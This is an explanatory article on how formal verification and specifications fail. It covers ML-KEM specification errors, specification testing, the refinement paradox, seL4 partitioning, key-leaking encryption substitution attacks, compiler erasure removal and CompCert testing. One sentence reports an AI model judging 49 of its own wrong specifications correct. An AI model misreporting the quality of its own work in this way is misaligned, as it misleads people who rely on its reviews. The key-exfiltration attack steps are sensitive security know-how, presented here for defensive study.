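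CE Labs, the name some sources use for the company, is a spin-off that took over the cryptographic engineering in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). The remaining company has since renamed itself pereq. According to Cryspen's blog, pereq has published a new version of hax and used it to verify a hash function in a variant of libcrux for small devices. It doesn't seem to have directly answered the claims about the ML-KEM specification, and it is unclear whether anyone has corrected the two errors.

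### A wrong constant in ML-KEM

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To keep messages short, it *compresses* many of these numbers to d bits, and the receiver *decompresses* them. Decompression takes a d-bit number x and returns the whole number nearest to 3329x / 2^d. The standard asks for this, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

> ⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Adding half the divisor before rounding down has the effect of rounding to the nearest whole number. The formal specification had a different constant:

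> ⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

Half of 3329, rounded down, is 1664. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329, and the author seems to have used it for both functions.

| d | x | Standard | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, where the surplus in the constant is larger than the divisor. For d = 11, the surplus is 1664 − 1024 = 640 and the divisor is 2048, so the formulas disagree only if dividing 3329x + 1024 by 2048 leaves a remainder of at least 1408. Because 3329 is odd, each remainder from 0 to 2047 occurs for exactly one x, so the formulas disagree on 640 of the 2,048 inputs. The critics' worked examples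 stop at d = 10, which may be why they missed this.

The other error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials by converting them to another form, in which multiplication is fast, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything in the ordinary form. Encryption does this twice. The specification left out the second conversion back, so it added a polynomial in one form to a polynomial in the other. The Rust code converted back both times. An English comment in the code described the step correctly, but a formal annotation a few lines below it repeated the specification's mistake.

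### Why no proof failed

Since the code was right and the specification was wrong, nobody could have proved that the code met the specification. An attempted proof would have failed, and somebody would then have had to find out why. This contradicts Symbolic Software's claim that finished proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. A proof compares two descriptions of the same function, so it can expose a mistake in either, unless both contain the same mistake.

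The comparison never took place because Cryspen's build files *admitted* the module that linked the encryption code to its specification. In F*, admitting a module makes the verifier accept its claims without checking them, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. The function with the forgotten conversion was also labelled so that the tools would skip its proof.

A third finding was a false lemma, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers, ranging from 0 to 4095, all fit into a single bit. Someone had apparently copied it from the one-bit case in a change titled "remove admit". The build admitted slow modules by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on the full check. The project's status file listed the module as verified for correctness, although a comment at the top of the module gave its status as "Lax".

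This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. The verification run may well have passed each time, but with these modules admitted. The package description, Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), also lists serialization and the high-level algorithms as formally verified, and the admitted modules belong to those parts. The critics have the stronger case on this point. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and attributed the difference between the two projects to how they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically.

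### Running the specification on known answers

The simplest way to test a specification is to run it on the official test vectors and compare the results. This requires the specification to be *executable*, meaning that a computer can calculate with it. ML-KEM encryption decompresses every bit of the message, so a single encryption vector would almost certainly have exposed both errors. Cryspen did use official vectors, but Bhargavan describes running them on the library's algorithms, which were correct.

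Test vectors cover few inputs, so they can miss a mistake in a rare case. PT Security's *Apple has published the formal verification results for its implementations* reports that Apple and Galois, while verifying an implementation of ML-DSA, found a missing step in an early version that ordinary tests had not detected. That error was in code, but the same tests could have missed it in a specification too. Testers can improve their chances of catching mistakes by targeting known types. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* (2026) does this for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with 1,296 test runs across fifteen implementations.

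Most software has no official test vectors, so somebody has to work out the right answers first. For a payroll program, that might mean calculating a few dozen payslips by hand.

### Proving what ought to follow

A tester can also state a property that should follow from the specification and try to prove it. For example, decompressing zero should give zero. The faulty ML-KEM specification gives 104 when d = 4, so the proof fails, but it gives ⌊1664 / 2048⌋ = 0 when d = 11, so the proof succeeds.

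A more ambitious property is that decompressing a number and compressing the result gives the original number back. It sounds like a thorough test because it covers every x, yet the faulty specification has this property. With d = 4 and x = 1, decompression gives 312, and compression then computes:

> ⌊(16 × 312 + 1664) / 3329⌋ = ⌊6656 / 3329⌋ = 1

The same happens for every x and every d in use. If r is the faulty result, 2^d × r is greater than 3329x + 1664 − 2^d and at most 3329x + 1664. Compression adds 1664, which gives a number between 3329x and 3329x + 3328. It then divides by 3329 and rounds down, which gives x. So a tester could prove a general and sensible theorem about this specification and become more confident in a wrong constant.

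Small, specific cases often work better. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents tools and methods for testing specifications in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier. It recommends short proofs about particular inputs and outputs, which it compares to unit tests. For the sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order, the tester might pick the input 42, 1, 500 and the output 42, 500, and try to prove that the specification rejects the pair. When that proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification *accepts* the pair. This proof succeeds, which shows that the specification wrongly allows the output to omit a number.

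Goldweber and colleagues put errors into five small specifications and wrote 70 of these proofs for them. They found every error, though they knew roughly where to look because they had put the errors there. About 30 percent of the proofs needed extra help from a person, on average less than two lines.

QBFT was a better test. Computers in a blockchain network use this protocol to agree on the next block even if some of them cheat. Its specification includes an *adversary*, a description of what the cheating machines can do, which should be anything short of breaking the cryptography. Goldweber and colleagues tried to prove that a cheating machine can take signatures out of one type of message and pass them on in another, and found that the specification didn't allow it. When they corrected this, the proof of the whole protocol failed, and they could construct a concrete safety violation.

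The reason was a second error, which let a cheating machine send honest machines' signatures that it had never received. A third error allowed new blocks to arrive already carrying a full set of signatures. One error made the adversary too weak and the other two made the specification too permissive. Together, they allowed the proof to succeed. The protocol's designers confirmed all three errors.

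### Asking for wrong answers

Testing a specification only on correct outputs can't reveal that it is too weak. The sorting specification without the permutation clause passes every such test because it accepts any sorted list. To find the gap, a tester has to supply wrong outputs and check whether the specification rejects them.

Verus-SpecGym measures how much this matters. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked them to write formal specifications, not programs. Each specification has a *precondition*, which describes the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which describes the correct outputs for each of them. The evaluation uses four kinds of test:

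- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept (80 per problem on average)
- invalid inputs, which it should reject (21)
- correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept (78)
- wrong outputs, which it should reject (55)

In one of their examples, the task is to find the *first* position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A postcondition that requires only some position where 20 occurs also accepts 3, and only a test that checks whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs will catch this error.

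Wrong answers that test a specification well are hard to invent. Codeforces lets competitors attack each other's programs with inputs designed to break them, and Agarwal and colleagues took most of their invalid inputs and wrong outputs from these attacks. They then compiled each specification into code they could run on the tests.

| Model | Passed all tests that should be accepted | Passed all four kinds |
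|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the success rates are already dated. The difference between the columns is more useful. It shows that almost a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. The figures for the last three models are a weaker measure of understanding, because many of their specifications didn't compile.

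GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. It wrote a wrong specification for 187 problems with a single correct answer, but could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. Asking the model to review its own specifications couldn't replace running tests, because it declared 49 correct out of 191 that compiled but were wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues had the advantage of problems with clear answers and a crowd of competitors who had already attacked the solutions. Elsewhere somebody has to produce the wrong answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, do it by running a program on chosen inputs and altering the outputs. For a routine that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list, their examples are these:

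| Input | Real output | Altered output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| empty list | −1 | 99 |

A specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in a non-empty list rejects one of the four altered outputs, the 3. If it also requires the result to occur in the list, it rejects three. Neither version covers the empty list. Huang and colleagues use this score to train models that write specifications. On one benchmark of unfamiliar programs, the score was 26 percent higher than with ordinary training on examples.

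This method treats the program's behaviour as correct. If the program is wrong, the altered output may be the right one, and a specification would score higher for rejecting it. At some point, a person has to judge whether the outputs are right.

Some published specifications written by people also fail similar tests. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, used automatically generated cases to check specifications in widely cited benchmarks for verified programming. According to an announcement of the post, about 10 percent of the human-written specifications were too weak.

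### Changing the specification on purpose

If a program already has a proof, the tester can use it to look for weak spots. Take a routine that doubles a positive whole number x, with a specification that says only:

> result ≥ x

The tester changes ≥ to > and runs the proof again. It still succeeds, because 2x is always greater than x. So the original specification allowed the code to return x unchanged, which it never does. The tester now has to decide whether users would mind if it did.

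IronSpec automates most of the *mutation testing* of a specification. It makes one small change to the specification at a time and discards changes that leave it equivalent or weaker, since the original proof would still succeed. It also discards changes that would make the proof *vacuous*, so that the proof no longer constrains the program. It then reruns the full proof for each remaining version and reports those that pass.

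IronSpec also has a much simpler check, about 300 lines of code, that flags any specification whose output doesn't depend on the input or is partly unconstrained. The sorting specification that requires only ordered output fails this check.

Goldweber and colleagues tried these three methods on fourteen specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten errors, including at least one in each of the six systems. The quick check first pointed to five of the errors, the small proofs to the three in QBFT, and mutation to the other two. Two of the five were in Amazon's Encryption SDK, where the specification would have allowed an encryption routine that returns a single zero byte for every message. The specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, would have allowed operations that always return an error. The code appeared to be correct in all five cases that the quick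 check flagged, but a proof against a weak specification would not stop a later change from breaking it.

Mutation also raises false alarms. Across all the tests, 61 changed specifications passed, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them harmless. Of the 61, 36 came from small specifications with known errors and 25 from real systems. All 13 false alarms were among those 25, so about half of the alarms from real systems were false. Each took between tens of minutes and a few hours to investigate. The largest runs kept a cluster of 21 servers busy for up to three hours.

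The method can't find a mistake that the code and the specification share. In the two blockchain protocols, it found problems only in the descriptions of their environment, not in the main safety properties. Those properties may have been sound, or they may have had flaws that no single small change could expose.

### A second specification

A tester who suspects a shared mistake can have someone else write the specification again from the original source. Bhargavan's workflow diagram shows two formal specifications based on the same standard, one in F* for HACL* and one in EasyCrypt, a different proof language, for the libjade library. If the two authors work separately, a slip such as the 1664 will probably appear in only one version, and comparing the versions on a few inputs will reveal it. In libcrux, the Rust code could have served as the second version, since it agreed with the standard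 and disagreed with the specification.

Comparing a specification with the code it describes can also reveal bugs in the code. When Cryspen tested its formal specifications of some Rust libraries against the libraries themselves, it found and fixed bugs in the libraries.

A second specification does not catch errors in the standard or sentences that both authors misread in the same way. Writing one also takes a lot of work, and there is less measured evidence for it than for mutation or negative tests. It makes most sense for something like ML-KEM, which has a short specification and is used in many products.

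### Why nobody can prove a specification adequate

All these methods look for errors, but none can show that no errors remain. Suppose a bank wants to prove that the specification of its payment system matches what it intended. It first has to state its intention formally, and can then prove that the specification allows only behaviours that this statement allows. But the statement is itself a second specification, and it may also leave something out. If the bank writes a third to check the second, the third may be incomplete too. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that proving a specification correct is "ultimately impossible".

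A test avoids this problem because a person supplies the expected answer. Someone who knows no formal logic can still tell that an empty list is the wrong result for sorting 3 and 1. People can misjudge cases too, but a single case, such as one payslip, is far easier to judge than a page of quantifiers. A failed test is also conclusive, unlike a passed one, because it shows that either the specification is wrong or the person was wrong about what they wanted. Both are worth knowing before anyone relies on the proof.

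Testing a specification takes much less work than the proof. Goldweber and colleagues were unfamiliar with daisy-nfsd, yet they confirmed the error within one or two hours of opening the code. For the larger protocols, a full set of small proofs took up to several days. In contrast, three researchers and four doctoral students worked on HACL*. Comparing two lines of the ML-KEM specification with the standard would have revealed the wrong constant, which had been in the file for eighteen months by the time it was found.

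## Finding what the specification leaves the author free to do

A specification that rejects every incorrect output can still accept several correct ones, leaving the program's author to choose among them. Suppose a payroll program must list employees in order of salary, and twenty of them earn the same amount. If the specification requires only that the output be a permutation of the input sorted by salary, those twenty can appear in any order.

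Usually nobody cares which order the program picks. But if the program also reads everyone's bank details, its author could make the order of the twenty names depend on those details and still meet the specification. Twenty names have enough possible orders to encode two eight-digit account numbers. If the payroll office deletes the bank details and publishes the list, anyone who knows the encoding can recover both numbers.

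A tester can look for such choices by trying to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input:

> If S allows output y for input x, and S also allows output y′ for input x, then y = y′.

Here the proof fails if two people earn the same salary. When a specification allows N outputs for an input, one run can carry up to log₂ N hidden bits. For the twenty names, N is 20!, which gives 61 bits. Requiring the program to keep tied employees in their original order removes the choice but rules out some fast sorting methods.

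### The refinement paradox

The problem also appears in a much smaller example:

> Specification: the output is 0 or 1.
> Program: output := secret bit.

The program refines the specification, so a proof kernel would accept the proof. Yet the program prints the secret.

The specification allows four combinations of secret and output, so whichever output appears, the secret could be 0 or 1. Someone who read only the specification might well conclude that the output reveals nothing. But refinement lets an implementation drop behaviours, and this program keeps only two of the combinations, 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, so its output reveals the secret.

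Researchers call this the *refinement paradox* and usually trace it to Jeremy Jacob and John McLean. It arises because functional correctness is a condition on each execution separately. Deng and Namjoshi (2018), in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, explain that a definition of leakage has to compare pairs of executions. A program leaks if an observer can distinguish two executions that have the same public inputs but different secrets.

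Mantel (2001) notes that most standard forms of refinement preserve safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens), but do not in general preserve properties about the flow of information. This looks less paradoxical on Morgan's (2009) account, in which an implementation refines a specification when it keeps all the specification's good properties of a kind chosen beforehand, and the usual choice leaves out secrecy.

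A leak like this can be accidental, but an author could also create one deliberately. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003) describes a "mole", a user with access to secrets who passes them to an outsider in a code the two have agreed on.

### How seL4 keeps partitions apart

The specification in the seL4 kernel's functional-correctness proof let the scheduler pick any program that was ready to run. A kernel could meet that specification and still base its choice on one program's secrets, which other programs could then infer from when they were scheduled. The seL4 team had to deal with this problem when it proved the confidentiality theorem.

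Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, divide the programs into *partitions*, which the seL4 documentation now calls domains. A policy sets out which partitions may send information to which others. The proof comes down to a condition on single steps of the kernel. For any partition p, take one step from state s to state t and another from s′ to t′:

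> If s and s′ look the same to p and to the scheduler,
> and also to the running partition whenever the policy lets that partition send to p,
> then t and t′ look the same to p.

If s′ equals s, the two states look the same to every partition, so the condition requires any two steps from s to have results that look the same to p. The team therefore had to remove every choice whose outcome a partition could see, including the scheduler's free choice, but could keep the rest. The one-bit specification fails this test regardless of how it is implemented, because 0 and 1 look different.

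Refinement also preserves the condition, because the condition covers every pair of steps the specification allows, and an implementation that drops some steps has only some of those pairs.

Besides removing the choice from the specification, the team had to change the kernel, because an ordinary priority scheduler leaks information even when it is specified exactly. A high-priority program could send a signal by being busy or idle, and a lower-priority program could detect it by whether it got to run. Murray and colleagues describe partition scheduling as the only change they made to the kernel. The kernel runs the partitions in a fixed rotation, each for a set number of clock ticks. Priorities apply only within a partition, and if no program there is ready, the processor idles until the next partition's turn.

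This reduces performance somewhat. In the schedule that Murray and colleagues draw, a full rotation takes 34 ticks, and the third partition gets 12 of them in a row. If something urgent happens in that partition just after its turn ends, the partition has to wait 22 ticks to respond, even if the others have nothing to do.

Under the resulting theorem, a partition can learn in one step only from its own state, from the scheduler, and from the running partition if the policy allows that partition to send to it. The scheduler can send information to every partition, so the policy forbids any partition to influence it. Otherwise, information could pass through the scheduler from any partition to any other. A partition may learn that another has run, because the schedule is public, but nothing about the other's state. The policy can also restrict the route that information takes. For example,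 it could let an internet partition send to a malware filter and the filter send to a work partition, while blocking the direct route.

The theorem requires the communication channels between partitions to stay fixed, in addition to the assumptions about devices and timing that the seL4 Foundation lists. Within a partition, programs can use all the other system calls. The information-flow proof took 27,756 lines, compared with about 150,000 for functional correctness. The extra work was moderate only because the team already had the larger proof to build on.

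### Encryption that leaks its own key

Encryption programs often need to make a free choice. In *randomised encryption*, the program picks a fresh random value for each message, so encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts. In many schemes this value is an *initialisation vector*, or IV, which the program sends unencrypted with the ciphertext. The receiver can decrypt the message whatever the IV is.

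*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies *algorithm substitution attacks*, in which someone replaces the encryption code with a version that contains an extra key known only to the attacker. The altered code must still produce ciphertexts that the normal decryption program can read. It would therefore satisfy a specification that requires only that decryption return the original message.

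The simplest attack needs one ciphertext. The altered code encrypts the user's key under the attacker's key and uses the result as the IV, which looks random to anyone without the attacker's key. The code can do this only once, because a repeated IV would look suspicious, so it has to store a record that it has done so. If a restart erases that record, the same IV appears again.

Another version needs no memory. For each message, with a 128-bit user key, the altered code does the following:

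1. It picks a random position in the key, from 1 to 128.
2. It joins the key bit at that position, the position itself (7 bits) and 120 random bits.
3. It encrypts these 128 bits under the attacker's key and uses the result as the IV.

The attacker decrypts each IV and learns one bit of the key, often one that an earlier message has already revealed. When j positions are still missing, a new message has a chance of j/128 of supplying one of them, so the next new bit takes 128/j messages on average. Adding these up gives the expected total:

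> 128 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/128) ≈ 695

Bellare and colleagues give the approximation k ln(k), which comes to 621 for a 128-bit key. At 1,400 bytes per ciphertext, roughly the size of a network packet, 695 ciphertexts make about a megabyte of traffic. An attacker could stop sooner, when 20 bits are still missing, after about 235 messages on average, and try the roughly one million remaining keys.

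Hiding the IV does not prevent the attack. In a more general version, the altered code keeps a counter j and tries random values until a secret function of the ciphertext, computed with the attacker's key, equals bit j of the user's key. This takes two attempts on average. After 128 ciphertexts the attacker has the whole key, whatever the messages were. The attack works almost every time even if the encryption scheme uses only about 7 bits of randomness per message.

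Bellare and colleagues proved that users can't detect these attacks from the ciphertexts, even if they know their own keys, unless they can break the cipher that the attacker uses. Users would therefore have to inspect the code to find an attack. Bellare and colleagues thought such an attack plausible even in open-source software, because libraries such as OpenSSL are complex and few experts review them, but they had no evidence that anyone had used one. People may inspect verified software even less, because they rely on a proof partly to avoid reading the code.

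A stricter specification can help by treating the IV as an input and giving the exact ciphertext for each combination of key, message and IV. This fully determines the encryption code's output, but it leaves open how the IV is chosen. The code that supplies the IV may lie outside the proof, so someone still has to prove that it passes on the output of the machine's random-number generator unchanged, and to trust the generator.

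Bellare and colleagues propose removing the randomness. A scheme has *unique ciphertexts* if only one ciphertext decrypts to a given message for a given key, receiver state and any unencrypted data sent with the message, such as an address. The altered code must produce a ciphertext that decrypts correctly, and there is only one, so its output must match the honest code's. The attacker's advantage in telling the two apart is therefore exactly zero, with no assumption about the strength of the cipher.

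Even if the honest encryption program is deterministic, altered code can send a bit by choosing between ciphertexts if the receiver would accept more than one for the same message. To prevent this, the example scheme that Bellare and colleagues give has both sides keep a counter, and the receiver rejects any message whose counter does not match its own. If one message gets lost, the receiver rejects everything after it, so the scheme suits a channel that delivers every message in order. Bellare and colleagues also showed how to adapt common schemes such as GCM, which are faster than their example.

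The guarantee covers encryption only. In *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, Armour and Poettering attack the decryption code, including in schemes that earlier work had considered resistant. Decryption code also holds the key, and outsiders can often see whether it has accepted a message. A full functional specification would help because it would fix the result for every input, including those the program must reject. In *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, Colombo and Vizár (2025) consider an attacker who both substitutes the code and extracts keys, a combination that earlier results had not covered.

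### Compilers that delete an erasure

An honest author can also lose a secret because a compiler makes use of its own freedom. Careful programmers erase a key from memory when they have finished with it:

```
key = read_key();
...              // use the key
key = 0;         // erase it
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, so that line counts as a *dead store*, a write with no effect on the result. Compilers routinely remove dead stores to make programs faster. If the compiler removes this one, the key stays in memory, where an attacker who exploits a fault elsewhere in the program may find it.

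This is correct by the rules of the language. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) point out in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* that researchers have formally proved this optimisation correct. Language standards such as C's often don't specify how much memory a program uses or how long it takes. The proofs follow the standard, so they model the state of the program but not of the machine underneath. In these models, a function's local variables vanish when the function returns. On a real machine, their values remain until something overwrites them.

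Other optimisations can expose secrets in similar ways. A compiler may merge a function into the one that calls it, which keeps the function's secrets for longer in memory that the program is using. It may also move an instruction that loads a secret ahead of the privilege check, and clear the secret if the check fails. The C standard gives compilers even more freedom over *undefined behaviour*, for which it sets no requirements. Overflow in signed arithmetic is undefined, so if a programmer writes a check for overflow after a calculation, the compiler may assume that overflow never happens and delete the check.

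A bug report on Sourceware, a site that hosts free-software projects, quotes a real function that contains this pattern. The function checks whether a user has a secret key by fetching the key. It then overwrites its copy to avoid leaving the key in memory, according to a comment in the code. Because the function never reads the copy again, a compiler may remove the overwrite.

Programmers have several defences, all with drawbacks. Turning off every optimisation can make a program about five times slower, according to D'Silva and colleagues. In C, marking a variable as `volatile` requires the compiler to keep every write to it, but programmers often misuse the keyword and some compilers have handled it wrongly. Microsoft supplies a function for erasing memory, but it helps only programmers who know they need it. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues surveyed the methods developers use in *Dead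 Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (2017), and built a version of the optimisation that does not remove erasures.

It would be convenient to let the compiler work normally and then check whether it has introduced a leak. Deng and Namjoshi proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs, even when dead-store removal is the only change. Their argument takes an arbitrary program Y and adds two lines, where h is secret and an attacker can read l at the end:

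> Y; l := h; l := 0

The last write is dead, so a compiler may remove it. The removal leaks h only if Y eventually finishes, because otherwise the program never reaches those lines. Checking for the leak therefore requires deciding whether Y finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. An algorithm can, however, quickly check that the removal is *correct*.

Deng and Namjoshi instead wrote a removal procedure that tracks which variables may depend on secrets and keeps any dead store it can't show is safe to remove. The compiled program therefore does some unnecessary work. The procedure guarantees only that removing dead stores adds no new leaks of this type. Deng and Namjoshi found that another transformation, which modern compilers depend on, can also leak information.

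### Taking the choices away

A deterministic specification is the simplest remedy when only the output matters. It allows only one answer for each input, so a later improvement that gives a different but equally good answer requires a new specification and a new proof. It also doesn't guarantee secrecy. For example, "the output equals the secret bit" is deterministic, although a reader of that specification would see the problem.

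An explicit information-flow property addresses secrecy directly, provided that someone decides who the observers are and what each can see. Morgan's *Shadow semantics* builds secrecy into refinement by tracking both what the program does and what an observer doesn't know. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) similarly requires that no step towards the implementation give an observer knowledge that the abstract model did not already allow. The model can permit some secrets to be revealed, which a useful program often needs. A password check, for example, has to reveal whether the guess was right.

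Another approach is to accept a specification only if *every* refinement of it is secure. Murray and Lowe, in *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*, found that this can raise false alarms for systems that combine a trusted component with unknown and possibly hostile ones. The test compares two behaviours, and the hostile component may act like one program in the first and a different program in the second. If no single program could do both, the leak isn't real, but someone still has to investigate it.

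The specification can require that a routine leave no copy of its secrets in memory. Proving this requires a machine model in which memory keeps its contents after a function returns, and the proof must show that the requirement still holds in the machine code after compilation. This is more work than a proof about the source program, but D'Silva and colleagues argue that existing proof techniques can be combined with more detailed machine models.

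A time limit stops a program from running for ever, but its running time can still leak information by varying within that limit. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 finishing times, each run can leak almost 10 bits, and 13 runs are enough to leak a 128-bit key. To prevent this, the specification would have to require that the running time not depend on the secret.

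## Testing the places where verified code meets unverified code

Even a specification without gaps covers only the verified code, and a working program usually also contains unverified code that opens files, sends messages and calls the operating system. The best evidence on how much trouble this causes comes from intensive testing of verified software: a C compiler, three distributed systems and a compression library.

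### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote mostly in the proof assistant Coq. It translates C into *assembly code*, a readable form of the processor's instructions, which an ordinary assembler then turns into machine code. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe its theorem roughly as follows:

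If CompCert compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the C code.

CompCert's theorem does not apply if a program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, so CompCert does not make a buggy program safe. The theorem also assumes that compilation succeeds, so CompCert may crash or reject a correct program without violating it. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem.

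### Six processor-years of random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. Several compilers translate the same program, and a script runs the resulting executables and compares their checksums. If one executable's checksum differs from the rest, the compiler that produced that executable is probably at fault. This method, called *differential testing*, has the great advantage that nobody needs to know the correct output in advance.

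Comparing compilers' results on a test program works only if the program has a single meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of *unspecified* behaviour, for which it allows several results. If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could produce different results. Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exists to avoid generating such programs.

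Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was no exception at first. Version 1.6 for PowerPC processors got this function wrong:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
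}
```

The function compares −1 with `1 && x`, which is either 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. The comparison should have been signed, because an unsigned comparison reads the bits of −1 as 4,294,967,295. This fault and five like it were in CompCert's *front end*, the unverified code that reads the C program and prepares it for the verified passes. The verified passes presumably compiled their input correctly, but that input was already wrong. CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part to cover these conversions.

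Two further faults led to instructions like this one, which reserves space on the stack:

```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

A PowerPC processor has only 16 bits for the offset in this instruction, so the offset must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert's machine model did not include that limit, so the proof covered an instruction that no PowerPC processor can execute. The developers had relied on the assembler to reject offsets that were too large, and it did, so no wrong code was produced. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into 21,104, and the program would have moved the stack pointer in the wrong direction.

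Yang and colleagues also made CompCert crash a few times, which the theorem permits. They found no faults in its *middle end*, the passes that rearrange and optimise a program, although every other compiler they tested had them. By early 2011 they had spent about six processor-years testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they could not get to produce wrong code using Csmith.

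Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so it could miss bugs in how compilers handle them. Differential testing also can't reveal a mistake that every compiler makes, though Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. These limits applied to all the compilers tested, so they don't explain why CompCert did so much better.

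John Regehr, who co-wrote Csmith, presents differential testing as an alternative to checking whether CompCert's formal models of C and of the processor are right. Ten years later, Monniaux and Boulmé checked those models.

### Everything CompCert's proof depends on

Monniaux and Boulmé searched the official version of CompCert and two extended versions for anything that could lead to wrong code despite the proof. The table is based on their list.

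| Part | What has to be right | Faults they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Coq | It accepts only valid proofs | About one critical bug a year, none known to have affected CompCert |
| Translation of CompCert from Coq into OCaml, an ordinary programming language | The OCaml program behaves as the Coq code does | None known to cause wrong code |
| Axioms and handwritten OCaml code | The axioms are consistent, and helper functions give the same answer to the same question | None known to cause wrong code |
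| Front end and model of C | They agree with the C standard | Wrong variable used in a size calculation |
| Expansion of compound instructions | Each expands into the right sequence of real ones | Wrong code for copying memory |
| Printing of assembly code | The text matches the instruction in the model | Swapped operands |
| Model of the processor | Instructions do what the model predicts | Missing limits and missing side effects |
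| Assembler and linker | They translate and combine the code faithfully | None described |
| Conventions for calling other code | Code from other compilers passes values in the same way | None described |
| Run-time library | Memory allocation always succeeds, and arithmetic routines are correct | The first assumption is false, but no known optimisation relies on it |

The printing faults are simple. The last stage of CompCert contains a long list that gives the text for each instruction. One entry put the operands in the wrong order for some instructions that multiply and add in one step. In CompCert-KVX, an extended version, the entry for "nand" printed "and", which gives the opposite result in every bit. Both kinds of instruction are rare, so the mistakes went unnoticed until somebody happened to generate those instructions. Random programs exposed the "nand" mistake.

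The memory-copy fault was more dangerous because the faulty code compiled, assembled and linked without errors or warnings. CompCert treats copying a block of memory as a single instruction, which unverified code later expands into a series of loads and stores. That unverified code has to check which of the registers involved are the same, and the check was wrong on four types of processor.

Another group of faults never produced wrong code, but could have done so later. The machine model records which registers each compound instruction overwrites, and on several processors this record was incomplete. The omission was harmless because CompCert did not keep anything important in those registers at the time. One of these registers holds the *return address*, where the program continues when a function ends. Compilers often skip saving this address in functions that call no others. If someone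 had added that optimisation for the affected processors, the proof would still have succeeded, but some functions would have returned to the wrong place.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no faults in the verified parts. Most of the faults they found were in the code that expands and prints instructions, and they think systematic tests of every case would deal with these. They found none from the axioms or from the translation into OCaml, although academic researchers put a lot of effort into removing both. They would instead prioritize testing the processor model against real processors.

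Joining two verified programs can also create an unverified interface. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, argued against compiling the verified seL4 kernel with the verified CompCert compiler, because the two projects use different logics and nobody can be certain that they define C the same way. He preferred to compile with GCC and rely on seL4's machine-code proof.

Developers who extend CompCert continue to use tests alongside proofs, as they describe in *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023).

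### Three distributed systems

A compiler reads a file and writes a file, but a distributed system runs on several machines that must stay consistent with each other even when messages get lost and machines crash. The machines do this by following a set of rules called the *protocol*. Verified distributed systems also have a *shim*, a layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system.

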